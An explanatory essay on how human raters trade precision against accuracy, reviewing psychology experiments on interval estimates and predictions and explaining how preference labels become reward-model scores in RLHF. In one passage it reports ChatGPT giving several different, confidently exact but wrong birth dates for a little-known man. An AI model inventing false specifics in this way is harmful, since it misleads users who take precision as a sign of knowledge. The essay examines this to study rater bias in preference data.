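# How human raters trade precision against accuracy in preference data

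## What does it mean for an answer to be coarse, and what does a preference label record?

When people compare two answers to the same question, one is often more exact and the other more likely to be true. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how people make this trade-off, both in the answers they give and in the estimates they prefer to receive. Companies now use the same judgment to train AI assistants. They show people pairs of machine-written answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the assistant to write more answers like those. If the raters favour exact answers too much or too little, the assistant can learn the same bias.

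### One birthday, four grains

The question "When was Albert Einstein born?" has several true answers, including "14 March 1879", "1879", "the 1870s" and "the 19th century". They differ in grain, which is how finely an answer narrows the possibilities. The full date leaves one possible day, the year leaves 365, the decade 3,652 and the century more than 36,000. An answer is coarse if it is less detailed than the one it is compared with, so "1879" is coarse next to the full date but fine next to the century.

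Each of these answers sits inside the next. Anyone who is right about the day is automatically right about the year, while it is quite possible to get the day wrong and the year right. So

P(day right) ≤ P(year right) ≤ P(decade right) ≤ P(century right).

A person with a hazy memory might put these chances at 30%, 70%, 90% and 99%. Someone with the birth certificate would put all four at 100%, so a coarser answer is always at least as likely to be true as a finer one, but not always more likely. This holds because each coarser answer includes the finer ones. "The 1880s" covers ten times as many years as "1879", but it is false because it doesn't include 1879.

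People also give coarse answers because they often remember the gist of a fact after forgetting the details, as Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) point out in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. Language models can be in a similar position. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) repeatedly asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a much less famous man, was born. The replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was always right, but the model gave a full date each time instead of just the year.

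A coarser answer is more likely to be correct but less informative, meaning that, taken as true, it reduces the asker's uncertainty less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, called this conflict an accuracy-informativeness trade-off. Their example was a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, which will very probably come true but is of little use. If an answer is coarse enough, it becomes trivial. "Earth" is a correct reply to a question about where someone was born, but as Yona and colleagues observe, one could give it without knowing who the person was.

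Places and descriptions have grain too, though the nesting is easier to see in dates. *InFact* (2025), a paper on making models' answers more informative, lists the hospital, Honolulu and the United States as three correct answers to where Barack Obama was born. Grain is different from the amount of detail. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, compare "The skateboarder won the competition" with a version that adds "and set a new record". The longer sentence tells the reader more, but "the skateboarder" is equally coarse in both.

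Accuracy can mean whether an answer is true or, for an estimate, how close it is to the truth. The answer "10 March 1879" is false, but it is fairly accurate as an estimate because it is four days off.

### Coarse, hedged, withheld or padded

An answer to the Einstein question can hold back in several ways, and researchers often study more than one of them at once:

- Coarse answer: "1879."
- Hedge: "Probably 14 March 1879."
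- Abstention: "I don't know."
- Vague padding: "Einstein was born in the 19th century, at a time of great change in Europe, when science was advancing and many important thinkers were at work."

A hedge lowers the confidence that the speaker expresses but does not make the answer coarser. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) gives the example "probably March 10, 1879", which does not tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. The answer "1879" shows that the speaker will commit to the year but not to the month or day. A rater who marks down "probably" may therefore be reacting to a lack of confidence, and might have been happy with a confident "1879".

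A little experimental evidence suggests that people do not treat expressing doubt and giving a coarser answer as substitutes. Ackerman and Goldsmith had students answer numerical questions with intervals as wide or narrow as they liked. In one version the students also rated their confidence in each answer; in another, with 24 students, they did not. If students had used low ratings to excuse over-precise answers, removing the ratings should have produced coarser answers, but the answers were about equally coarse in both versions. This is a null result from small groups, and a confidence rating typed for an experimenter is not quite the same as a "probably" inside a sentence, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

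The case for treating abstention separately, rather than as the coarsest possible answer, is stronger. People evidently regard admitting ignorance as different from giving an extremely broad answer, and often as better. In a further experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students 40 numerical questions and let them choose between an interval of any width and a "don't know" button. The students could always have avoided error by answering "between 0 and 10 million", but they pressed the button for about 38% of the questions, and more often for the hard ones (45%) than for the moderate ones (30%). A rater's dislike of refusals is therefore poor evidence about how the same rater would treat a coarse answer such as "the 1870s".

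The idea of vague padding comes from the AI literature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In its example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. Its claims are coarser, but they are also more numerous and cover more ground. A rater who prefers the vague answer may like its breadth, and one who rejects it may dislike filler, so neither choice shows whether the rater would prefer "1879" or "14 March 1879" if each appeared on its own.

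The bundling can be hard to undo. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) automatically searched preference datasets for differences between paired answers that predict which one raters chose. One difference they found in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is described as "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer". That description fits both the hedge and the abstention in the list above, so if raters dislike answers that match it, they could be reacting to only one of the two.

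### How a rater makes a label

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater picked after reading both. The prompt is the question or instruction that somebody typed. Developers can get two different answers by submitting the prompt to a language model twice, because the model generates its words partly at random.

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, had each contractor rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time.

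Raters work fairly quickly. In *HREF* (2024), a project on evaluating how well models follow instructions, they spent about three minutes on each pair and had no reference answer to check against. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports about seven minutes for deliberately difficult questions with two long answers. Three minutes is plenty of time to look up Einstein's birthday, but not much to check every date, name and figure in two long answers, and a rater has no particular reason to single out the detail that is wrong.

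Preference labels often omit how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the response to a winner and a loser before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. The grades carry information about how consistently raters choose. When 10 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they picked the same side 74% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, but only 59% where they had called it slightly better. Those comparisons concerned how an assistant uses its memory of a user, not how precise its answers are. But if most people see little difference between "1879" and the full date, labels for that choice may also be noisy.

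A preference label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. Suppose a rater prefers "1879" to "10 March 1879". The rater may have known that the day was wrong, vaguely suspected it, or liked short answers, but the label is the same in every case. It doesn't establish that the chosen answer is true, either. As Lambert notes, that answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be false. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives an invented comparison in which a rater prefers "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to plain "Paris". Both replies name the same city equally precisely, so the rater rewarded the extra material, though the choice could easily be mistaken for a preference for precision.

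### A dataset without coarse answers

Preference labels can reveal a preference about grain only if the paired answers differ in grain, however many labels a developer collects. Movva and colleagues identify three sources of variation in a preference dataset: the prompts, the pairs of answers that models generate for each prompt, and the answer the rater picks from each pair. The first two determine what the dataset can measure, and raters affect only the third.

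A comparison of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, shows how much it matters how the answers are generated. Raters for both received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and the paired answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ in the content of their advice.

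If a developer samples "22 March 1958" and "19 May 1958" as Mark Bils's birth date, the two answers have equal grain, and even a million labels on such pairs would not show whether people prefer the year alone. This is a realistic worry because Yona and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to give specific answers even when those were wrong. When two answers do differ in grain, the finer one is often also longer and more confident, so a label doesn't show which of these differences the rater preferred. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with raters' choices but need not cause them. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, which probably excludes questions about birth dates.

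### From labels to scores, and from scores to answers

Developers turn the surviving labels into numbers with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The function can also be inverted to find the lead from the raters' choices. If raters choose the full date over the year in 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the full date's lead is the log of the odds, ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to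 other scores for the same prompt.

A reward model is a language model that developers train to produce such scores for any answer, including answers that no human has rated. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) averaged over the comparisons. The model gives each answer one number, with no separate scores for precision and truth. According to Lambert, honesty, helpfulness, tone, length and the rater's own psychology all go into that number.

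Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses that number as a reward. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, developers first train a model to imitate answers that people have written. They next fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To keep it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Leaving out a further term that some versions include, the training maximises the average of

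r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the assistant's probability of giving that answer, π₀ the starting model's probability, and β the strength of the penalty.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained assistant when the penalty is weak. The assistant that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the starting model gave "14 March 1879" and "1879" equally often, and 70% of raters chose the full date, which gives it a reward 0.85 higher. With β equal to 1, the trained assistant favours the full date by 70 to 30, as the raters did. With β at 0.1, the odds are nearly 5,000 to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a weak penalty still pushes the assistant towards giving the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

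Developers now get comparisons from LLM judges as well as human raters. These judges are language models prompted to choose between answers. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

### Too much or too little, compared with what?

To judge whether raters reward vagueness or false precision, we need a standard for how much the labels should favour coarse answers. The natural standard is how much an asker would favour them if the asker knew the truth about both answers.

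Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with a full date and the matching year. The year is correct in all 100 pairs, and the full date is correct in 60. If the askers want the exact day only when it is correct, then with full information they would choose the full date 60 times and the year 40 times. If raters choose the year in only 15 pairs, their labels favour coarse answers too little, and if they choose it in 55, their labels favour them too much. Even if raters choose the year in exactly 40 pairs, their labels could still be wrong, because those might not be the 40 pairs in which the full date is false.

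Raters can miss this standard because they fail to notice that a date is false, or because they notice but value detail differently than the asker does. The value they put on detail is the trade-off weight, meaning how much accuracy a judge gives up for a given gain in informativeness. Instructions can change this weight. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same contractor could reasonably have judged the same pair differently in each stage.

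The example simplifies what askers want. Someone sorting scientists by century has no use for the day. Someone who wants the day may still prefer "10 March 1879", which is false, to "the 19th century", which is true.

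## Do people prefer a precise answer that misses or a broad one that is right?

Most people choose a false but close answer over a true but extremely broad one, even when they know the correct answer. The main evidence comes from experiments with numerical estimates. Other experiments suggest that this preference has limits, because people also care a great deal about an answer being exactly right, or right about what matters most.

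### 159 countries

In 1995, Yaniv and Foster reported three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. One question in the third study was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The estimates were "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Participants were also given the correct answer, 159, so they could see that only the broad estimate was right. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% of them still judged "140 to 150" better.

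This choice resembles one between a full date and a century, because every number from 140 to 150 also lies between 50 and 300. The participants can't have chosen the narrow estimate because they mistakenly thought it was true, as raters might with most preference labels. But the broad estimate is 25 times as wide as the narrow one, and it's hard to see what anyone would use it for. We can't infer from the result how people would choose between "140 to 150" and, say, "130 to 170".

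Yaniv and Foster (1990) give a less lopsided example in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*. They asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A answered "$20 to 40 billion", aide B answered "$18 to 20 billion", and the true figure was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred B, although only A's range contains the true figure.

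Unlike in the UN question, respondents to the senator's question had to say which aide they would rather consult in future, which invites a judgment about the aide as well as the answer. Someone could reasonably think that B is better informed even though B's answer was false.

### A penalty for missing and a penalty for width

Yaniv and Foster explain these choices by proposing that people add together two penalties, one for error and one for width. The error penalty depends on how precise the speaker was. In one of their examples, John promises to come to a meeting at 5:00 pm, Bill promises to come around "fivish", and both arrive at 5:15. They are equally late, but John's lateness seems worse because he committed to a more exact time.

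To capture this, the model divides the distance between the estimate's midpoint and the truth by the width of the estimate, which gives the normalised error. If the second penalty grows with the natural logarithm of the width, the total is

L = |t − m| / g + α ln g,

where t is the true value, m the midpoint, g the width, and α the trade-off weight. People should prefer the estimate with the lower L. Because of the logarithm, doubling the width always adds the same amount, about 0.69α, whether the width grows from 5 to 10 or from 100 to 200. The choice of units doesn't matter either. Counting dollars instead of billions of dollars adds the same constant to both estimates.

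The two examples work out as follows:

| Estimate | Midpoint | Width | Distance from truth | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 countries | 145 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 50 to 300 countries | 175 | 250 | 16 | 0.064 |
| $18 to 20 billion | 19 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| $20 to 40 billion | 30 | 20 | 7.5 | 0.375 |

The midpoints of the two UN estimates are almost equally far from 159, so the large gap in normalised error comes almost entirely from the widths. The narrow estimate has a normalised error 1.336 higher than the broad one. Its greater precision outweighs this if α ln(250/10) is greater than 1.336, so α must be above about 0.415. For the education question, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1.375 / ln 10, or about 0.60. Anyone who chose the narrow estimate both times would therefore need an α of at least about 0.60. These are only lower bounds for the people in the majority,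 since someone with an α of 5 would have made the same two choices.

An interval includes the truth exactly when its normalised error is 0.5 or less, but the formula gives no bonus for this. Suppose a UN estimate is centred on 145 and the true answer is 159, an error of 14. The width with the lowest penalty is the error divided by α. With α at 0.6, that is 14/0.6, or about 23, which gives an estimate of roughly "133 to 157". Widening it to "131 to 159" would include the true answer but very slightly raise the penalty. It seems unlikely that many people who knew the answer would prefer the narrower estimate.

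The evidence that people weigh error against width is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula, which is probably wrong in some details. Several rival formulas predicted participants' rankings almost as well, and all the successful ones included some trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

### Wrong about a rare event

An estimate can also be informative because it picks out something unlikely. In an experiment published in 2002, 105 students at the University of California, San Diego, imagined arriving early for a class and meeting two people who claimed to be good at predicting events. One predicted that the next person through the door would be under 6 feet 8 inches tall, and the other predicted someone over 6 feet 8. The next person was 6 feet 7. When asked which was the better predictor, 56% of the students chose the one who had wrongly predicted someone over 6 feet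 8.

Other students read the same story with the heights changed to 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 7. The wrong prediction again missed by about an inch, but few students chose the person who had made it. About half of adults are taller than 5 feet 8, so neither prediction was bold. The comparison shows that the students' willingness to forgive a small miss depended on how bold the prediction was.

A second experiment, with 113 students, replaced the two people with two theories of earthquakes and asked which theory was more likely to be true. The students read that only 1 in 1,000 earthquakes in the area exceeds magnitude 6.0. One theory predicted an earthquake larger than 6.0 that day and the other predicted a smaller one. The earthquake measured 5.9. Again a small majority, 54%, chose the theory that predicted wrongly. Relatively few did so when the dividing line was 2.0, which half of all earthquakes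 exceeded.

The researchers also asked half of the students to explain their choice. Among them, support for the bold wrong prediction fell from 56% to almost 40% in the height story and from 54% to 43% in the earthquake story, possibly because it is easier to justify choosing a prediction that came true. The effect is uncertain, however, because each group had only about 26 to 28 students, and in the height experiment the researchers found a reliable effect of boldness but not of being asked to explain. In the earthquake experiment, students who had to explain their choice chose the wrong theory less often in the bold version but more often in the ordinary one, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

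Most people who explained why they chose the bold but wrong prediction mentioned rarity (9 out of 10 in the height story and 8 out of 11 in the earthquake story), which suggests they were rewarding it deliberately.

### Why a miss can be good evidence

Believing a theory more after it made a wrong prediction can be rational. The researchers gave a Bayesian argument for this, based on how evidence should change the probability of each theory. Suppose that a prediction of "larger than 6.0" means "probably larger than 6.0". Each theory then gives some probability to many magnitudes. If the two theories started out equally plausible, the more believable one is whichever gave 5.9 the higher probability.

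Suppose each theory's prediction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one magnitude. If the bold theory assigns a 69% probability to magnitudes above 6.0, its curve is centred on 6.5. If the timid theory assigns the same probability to magnitudes below 6.0, its curve is centred on 5.5. A magnitude of 5.9 is then slightly more probable under the timid theory, which made the correct prediction.

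If the timid theory gives a probability of about 98% that the earthquake will be smaller than 6.0, its curve has to be centred much lower, around 4.0. A magnitude of 5.9 is then 0.6 standard deviations from the centre of the bold curve and 1.9 from the centre of the timid one, which makes it about five times as probable under the bold theory. The bold theory wrongly predicted a magnitude above 6.0, but its prediction was still much closer to what happened.

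The argument therefore holds only if people think timid predictions are made with more confidence than bold ones. In a further experiment, the researchers asked 126 participants about this directly. For the 6-foot-8 version, 52% thought the timid predictor was more confident and only 17% chose the bold predictor. For the 5-foot-8 version, 53% thought both were about equally confident. In a separate group of 75 people, 79% read the earthquake predictions as statements of probability, not certainty. These results support the assumptions, but the researchers developed the argument after seeing the choices, and they did not claim that the students had reasoned optimally.

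The same argument applies to intervals. Imagine a bell curve centred on each aide's estimate of education spending, with 42% of its area inside the stated range. The narrow curve is tall and the broad one is low, and at $22.5 billion the narrow curve is still the higher of the two. In general, the narrow estimate does better in this comparison if it has the lower value of

ln g + 2z²n²,

where n is the normalised error and z is the number of standard deviations from the midpoint to the edge of the range. This is again a penalty for width added to a penalty for normalised error, except that the error is squared. A listener who was only trying to work out which aide knew more would therefore behave rather like the people in Yaniv and Foster's model.

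The conclusion is sensitive to the 42% figure, though. If the listener expects ranges to contain the truth more than about 47% of the time, the broad estimate is the better choice on the education question. The researchers used a low figure because the ranges people give for things they are unsure of often contain the truth less than half the time. But a listener who thinks the aides' ranges are nearly certain to contain the truth can't justify choosing the narrow estimate on Bayesian grounds.

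This argument is also about whom to believe, which isn't always the same as which answer to use. Nakamura (2010), in *Wrong prediction by experts provide more support than that by novices*, reports that people give a wrong prediction more credit when it comes from an expert.

### Exactly right or merely close

Even if people readily accept a near miss, they may not prefer predictions that are close on average. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) reports 16 studies of point predictions, which are single numbers such as a forecast high of 66 degrees. He argues that people value the chance of being right more than a small average error.

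In one study, 250 people saw a chart of the flowers that had bloomed in a garden. Each flower had five petals, some of them spotted. The most common number of spotted petals was five, the median was four, and the mean was 3.2. When asked to predict the number on the next flower, 68% gave an answer within half a petal of five. An answer of four would have minimized the average error, and 3.2 would have minimized the average squared error, the usual target in statistics.

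These participants made their own predictions, but Dietvorst also ran a version closer to rating, in which 250 people chose between three models that had predicted 5, 4 and 3.2 spotted petals on a flower. About 61% chose the model that predicted 5, 26% chose the one that predicted 4, and only 13% chose the one that predicted 3.2. A flower can't have 3.2 spotted petals, so the last result doesn't necessarily show a dislike of precision. People were willing to use a decimal when it could be exactly right. In another study, where a restaurant reviewer had only ever given half-star ratings such as 3.5, 86% of participants predicted a half-star rating.

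Dietvorst explains these choices by what he calls diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that people mind the step from a perfect prediction to a slightly wrong one more than an equal step between two wrong predictions. He tested this by asking people how happy they would be with errors of different sizes when predicting the number of spotted petals on a flower. On a nine-point scale, happiness fell by 2.30 points between a perfect prediction and one that was off by one petal, but by no more than 0.95 for each additional petal of error. For a bet on a die roll, the first drop was 5.25 points and the later ones were at most 0.20, which makes sense because a bet on a 1 loses whether the die lands on 2 or 6.

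The preference also affected decisions about money. In one experiment, 501 people practised predicting the output of a "number machine" alongside a statistical model, then chose whether to rely on themselves or on the model for a bonus. The model was always off by one for some participants, while for the others it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Both versions had the same average error and earned the same expected bonus, yet only 36% of participants chose the model when it was always slightly wrong, compared with 51% when it was sometimes exactly right.

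People will give up some closeness for a better chance of an exactly right answer, but they won't accept frequent large errors for an occasional one. Dietvorst gave another 504 people a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was exactly right in two trials out of ten but off by four or eight in the rest. This time 92% chose the model that was never exactly right. Diminishing sensitivity can explain both this result and the earlier one. If the penalty is the square root of the error, for instance, ten errors of one give a total penalty of 10, while four errors of four and four of eight give about 19.

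### Who wins, and by how much?

People also prefer predictions that get the most important part of an outcome right. Naborn (2024), working with Jonathan Bogard, asked 164 people to evaluate two election forecasts. One pundit predicted that Smith would win by 9%, and the other predicted that Jones would win by 1%. Smith won by 3%. The pundit who picked Jones was closer on the margin, missing by 4 points instead of 6, but participants preferred the one who picked Smith. The difference was moderately large, at 0.58 standard deviations.

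A follow-up with 443 people tested whether the preference for predictions that pick the right winner depends on how much the winner matters. In one version, two fans predicted the final result of a game. One said the Wildcats would win by 10, the other said the Bulldogs would win by 3, and the Wildcats won by 2. The other version applied the same predictions and result to the halftime score, when being ahead doesn't yet decide the game. Participants' preference for the fan who had picked the right team was weaker in the halftime version. This suggests that people give more weight to whichever part of the answer matters more in the situation, rather than applying a fixed rule about picking winners.

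Rewarding forecasters for picking the winner can lead people to choose the wrong forecaster. Naborn ran a simulated tournament using real professional forecasts of American football games. Forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closer on the margin. This small disadvantage matters only to someone choosing a forecaster for the future. Someone who cared only about who won the election had good reason to be more satisfied with the pundit who predicted that Smith would win.

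Another experiment in the same project was meant to remove skill from the comparison. Participants read that there had been a 60% chance of rain in an area full of one candidate's supporters, many of whom would stay at home if it rained. No rain fell and the candidate won. Participants still gave higher ratings to the forecaster who had picked that candidate, though luck seemed to have settled the result. But it's unclear from the scenario whether the forecasters had considered the weather. If one of them had and still judged the race correctly, the higher rating may not have been a mistake.

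### Where the findings conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between these experiments arises because they asked people to make different kinds of choice. In the UN question, one estimate was much coarser than the other. In Dietvorst's experiments the competing predictions were all single numbers, and in Naborn's both pundits named a winner and an exact margin. Because neither Dietvorst's nor Naborn's experiments offered a coarser but more accurate answer, they show how people judge error when precision is roughly equal, but not how much precision people would give up to avoid error.

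Dietvorst's evidence conflicts with Yaniv and Foster's formula on one point. When two predictions have the same width, their width penalties cancel, and the formula penalises each further unit of error equally. Dietvorst found that the first unit matters most and further error matters less. An error penalty that rises more slowly as the error grows would fix this and make the UN result easier to explain. Replacing the normalised errors of 1.4 and 0.064 with their square roots lowers the trade-off weight needed to favour "140 to 150" from about 0.415 to 0.29.

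The winner-picking results are harder to reconcile with the UN question, where 90% of people chose "140 to 150", which was wrong, over "50 to 300", which was right in the same yes-or-no sense as "Smith will win". The height and earthquake experiments suggest that people may give an answer credit for being right only to the extent that it could have been wrong. Picking the winner of a close election is difficult, while an estimate of "50 to 300" was almost certain to be right. In the 5-foot-8 version of the height story, where either prediction could easily have been wrong, most people chose the correct one. No single experiment here tested this explanation across intervals, point predictions and winners, so it remains a plausible reading of separate results.

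The election results also suggest how people might treat a wrong detail inside an otherwise correct answer. "Smith by 9%" has the wrong margin but the right winner. Someone who mainly wants to know Einstein's birth year might be just as forgiving of "10 March 1879", because the year is right. The halftime experiment suggests that the same person would be less forgiving if the day mattered.

People can prefer a coarse answer to a precise one when it is only moderately coarse. *How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?* (Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst, 2025) reports eight experiments with more than 5,300 participants on estimates for things like food deliveries and car journeys. People were more satisfied with a range, such as "30–40 minutes", than with a single time, such as "35 minutes", provided the range wasn't excessively wide. Dietvorst thinks ranges probably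 do well because they are more likely to seem right. This fits with the UN result if people reward estimates for being safe only up to some width, beyond which they penalize them for being useless.

### What the participants knew

Participants knew the truth in nearly all the comparisons where a precise answer missed. Yaniv and Foster told them the number of UN members and the amount of education spending. The height and earthquake stories included the outcome, as did Naborn's election and sports questions. In the delivery research, Hu (2021) describes 20 simulated trials in which participants saw an estimate and then the actual outcome. The main exception is Dietvorst's prediction tasks, where people saw how often each outcome had occurred but not what would happen next. In his experiments on choosing a model, they saw the correct answers during practice, but not before the choice that determined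 their bonus.

People who rate AI answers usually have no correct answer to compare with, so they have to guess the error penalty in Yaniv and Foster's formula. If a rater assumes that each speaker chose a width to match the likely error, both answers have the same expected normalised error. The error penalties then cancel, and the rater should choose the narrower answer whenever α is above zero. This rater would prefer "140 to 150" to "50 to 300" even if the UN had 250 members.

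The delivery experiments may overstate how well moderately coarse answers would do with raters who compare two answers once and never learn which was right. Participants in the experiments could see "35 minutes" repeatedly turn out wrong while "30–40 minutes" turned out right. Without that feedback, a rater can see that the range is less exact, but not that it is right more often.

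## Why do people favour precise answers, and when do they stop?

When people can't check an answer, they have few clues about how far to trust it, and they usually take precision as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Speakers often give more exact answers than their confidence justifies, which suggests that they anticipate this. But the advantage of precision can reverse once listeners learn that the speaker was wrong. It also largely disappears when a less exact answer is still useful and the speaker sounds sure of it.

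### What a full date implies

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people normally cooperate in conversation, following certain maxims and expecting others to do the same. The maxim of quantity is that speakers should give as much information as the situation requires and no more. The maxim of quality is that they should say only what they believe and have evidence for.

Listeners can use these maxims to infer what a speaker knows. If a helpful friend says that Einstein was born on "14 March 1879", she presumably has evidence for the day. If she says only "1879", either she doesn't know the day or she thinks nobody needs it. When the question obviously calls for a full date, she probably doesn't know the day.

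Suppose half of the speakers know the full date and the other half remember only the year. Those who know the date give it in full 90% of the time, while the others guess a full date 20% of the time. Hearing a full date then raises the chance that the speaker knows the date from 50% to 82%, and hearing only the year lowers it to 11%. The inference works only because speakers who don't know the date usually give just the year. If they also gave full dates 90% of the time, the listener would learn nothing from hearing one.

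How much detail a listener expects depends on the question and on who is asking. Ackerman and Goldsmith had three Israeli students judge when an answer became too coarse. They accepted "1920–1950" for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president but rejected "1900–1930" for David Ben-Gurion's immigration to what is now Israel. Both ranges span 30 years, but every Israeli high-school student learns about Ben-Gurion.

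More precise answers tend to be more accurate, but the relationship is weak. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, showed 40 people a list of facts containing four-digit numbers and then tested them on 20 of the facts. None of the correct answers ended in a zero, but slightly more than half of the participants' answers did, which suggests that people round when they are unsure. The correlation between precision and accuracy averaged 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Precision was more closely related to how confident people felt, with a correlation of 0.42.

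Seven of the participants gave every answer to the last digit. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Seven people are too few for a general conclusion, but Welsh and colleagues suspect that these participants typed arbitrary final digits when they didn't know the real ones. ChatGPT did much the same when it gave three different full birth dates for Mark Bils. A listener who assumed it was following Grice's maxims would have credited it with knowledge it didn't have.

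### Sounding sure

Confident speakers also seem more competent, even when their answers are no more precise than other people's. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) describes a study in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme chances than the results justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to consider them more knowledgeable. According to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked on the research, two thirds of the participants would have hired the overconfident adviser.

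In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers tried to sell their advice to other participants. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and they became more overconfident when they competed with one another. A press account, Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, adds that the advisers' answers grew more precise as the game went on. This escalation stopped when buyers could only decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Confidence and precision changed together in these experiments, so the buyers may have been paying for either.

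### Rewarded now, blamed later

Yaniv and Foster point out that speakers also get credit for being informative sooner than for being accurate. A listener can see immediately how informative an answer is, but the speaker gets credit or blame for accuracy only when the truth comes out. Ackerman and Goldsmith add that the truth may never come out, and that people generally give less weight to delayed rewards.

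A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that giving a precise answer immediately raises the speaker's standing by G, and that the speaker loses C if the listener later discovers an error. On average, the precise answer pays if

G > e · q · C,

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong and q is the chance that an error comes to light. For a speaker with a 40% chance of being wrong, precision pays when every error comes to light only if C is less than 2.5 times G. If only one error in ten comes to light, it pays as long as C is less than 25 times G. A speaker who discounts future losses would be bolder still.

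Neither pair of researchers varied when the correct answer was revealed, so the timing argument is a plausible but unproven explanation of how people answer questions. The evidence that people give overly exact answers is much stronger.

### Asked for 95%, right 43% of the time

Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges wide enough that they were 95% sure each included the truth. The ranges included it only 43% of the time, and no participant reached 95%. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best would have had to make them five times as wide.

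Widening ranges on this scale quickly makes answers useless. If someone estimates the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, a range five times as wide runs from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times as wide runs from below zero to 740 million.

Asking people to be nearly certain barely affected how precise their answers were. Another 44 participants answered the same questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation, choosing from preset levels of precision. Their ranges weren't significantly narrower than those of the people asked to be 95% sure.

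The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. In the 95% group, the average correlation between the logarithms of width and error was 0.76. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest treating a range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be, not as limits that almost certainly contain the truth. Someone who dates an event to a particular decade could easily be a decade out, but probably isn't out by a century. In the casual version, the error was more than ten times the width in only 1.8% of answers.

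These results could mean that people prefer informative answers, or that they overestimate what they know. Loose wording may also contribute. Welsh and colleagues argue that someone who answers "100 to 500" may not mean those limits exactly, and they found that allowing for this accounted for a 9% difference in calibration in another set of answers. To separate a preference for informative answers from overconfidence, researchers need to know how much people believe their own answers.

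### Giving answers they doubt

People can give coarser answers when their memory is poor. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes an earlier study by Fisher, in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon afterwards or 40 days later. Their statements were about 90% accurate after either delay, because the later ones were coarser.

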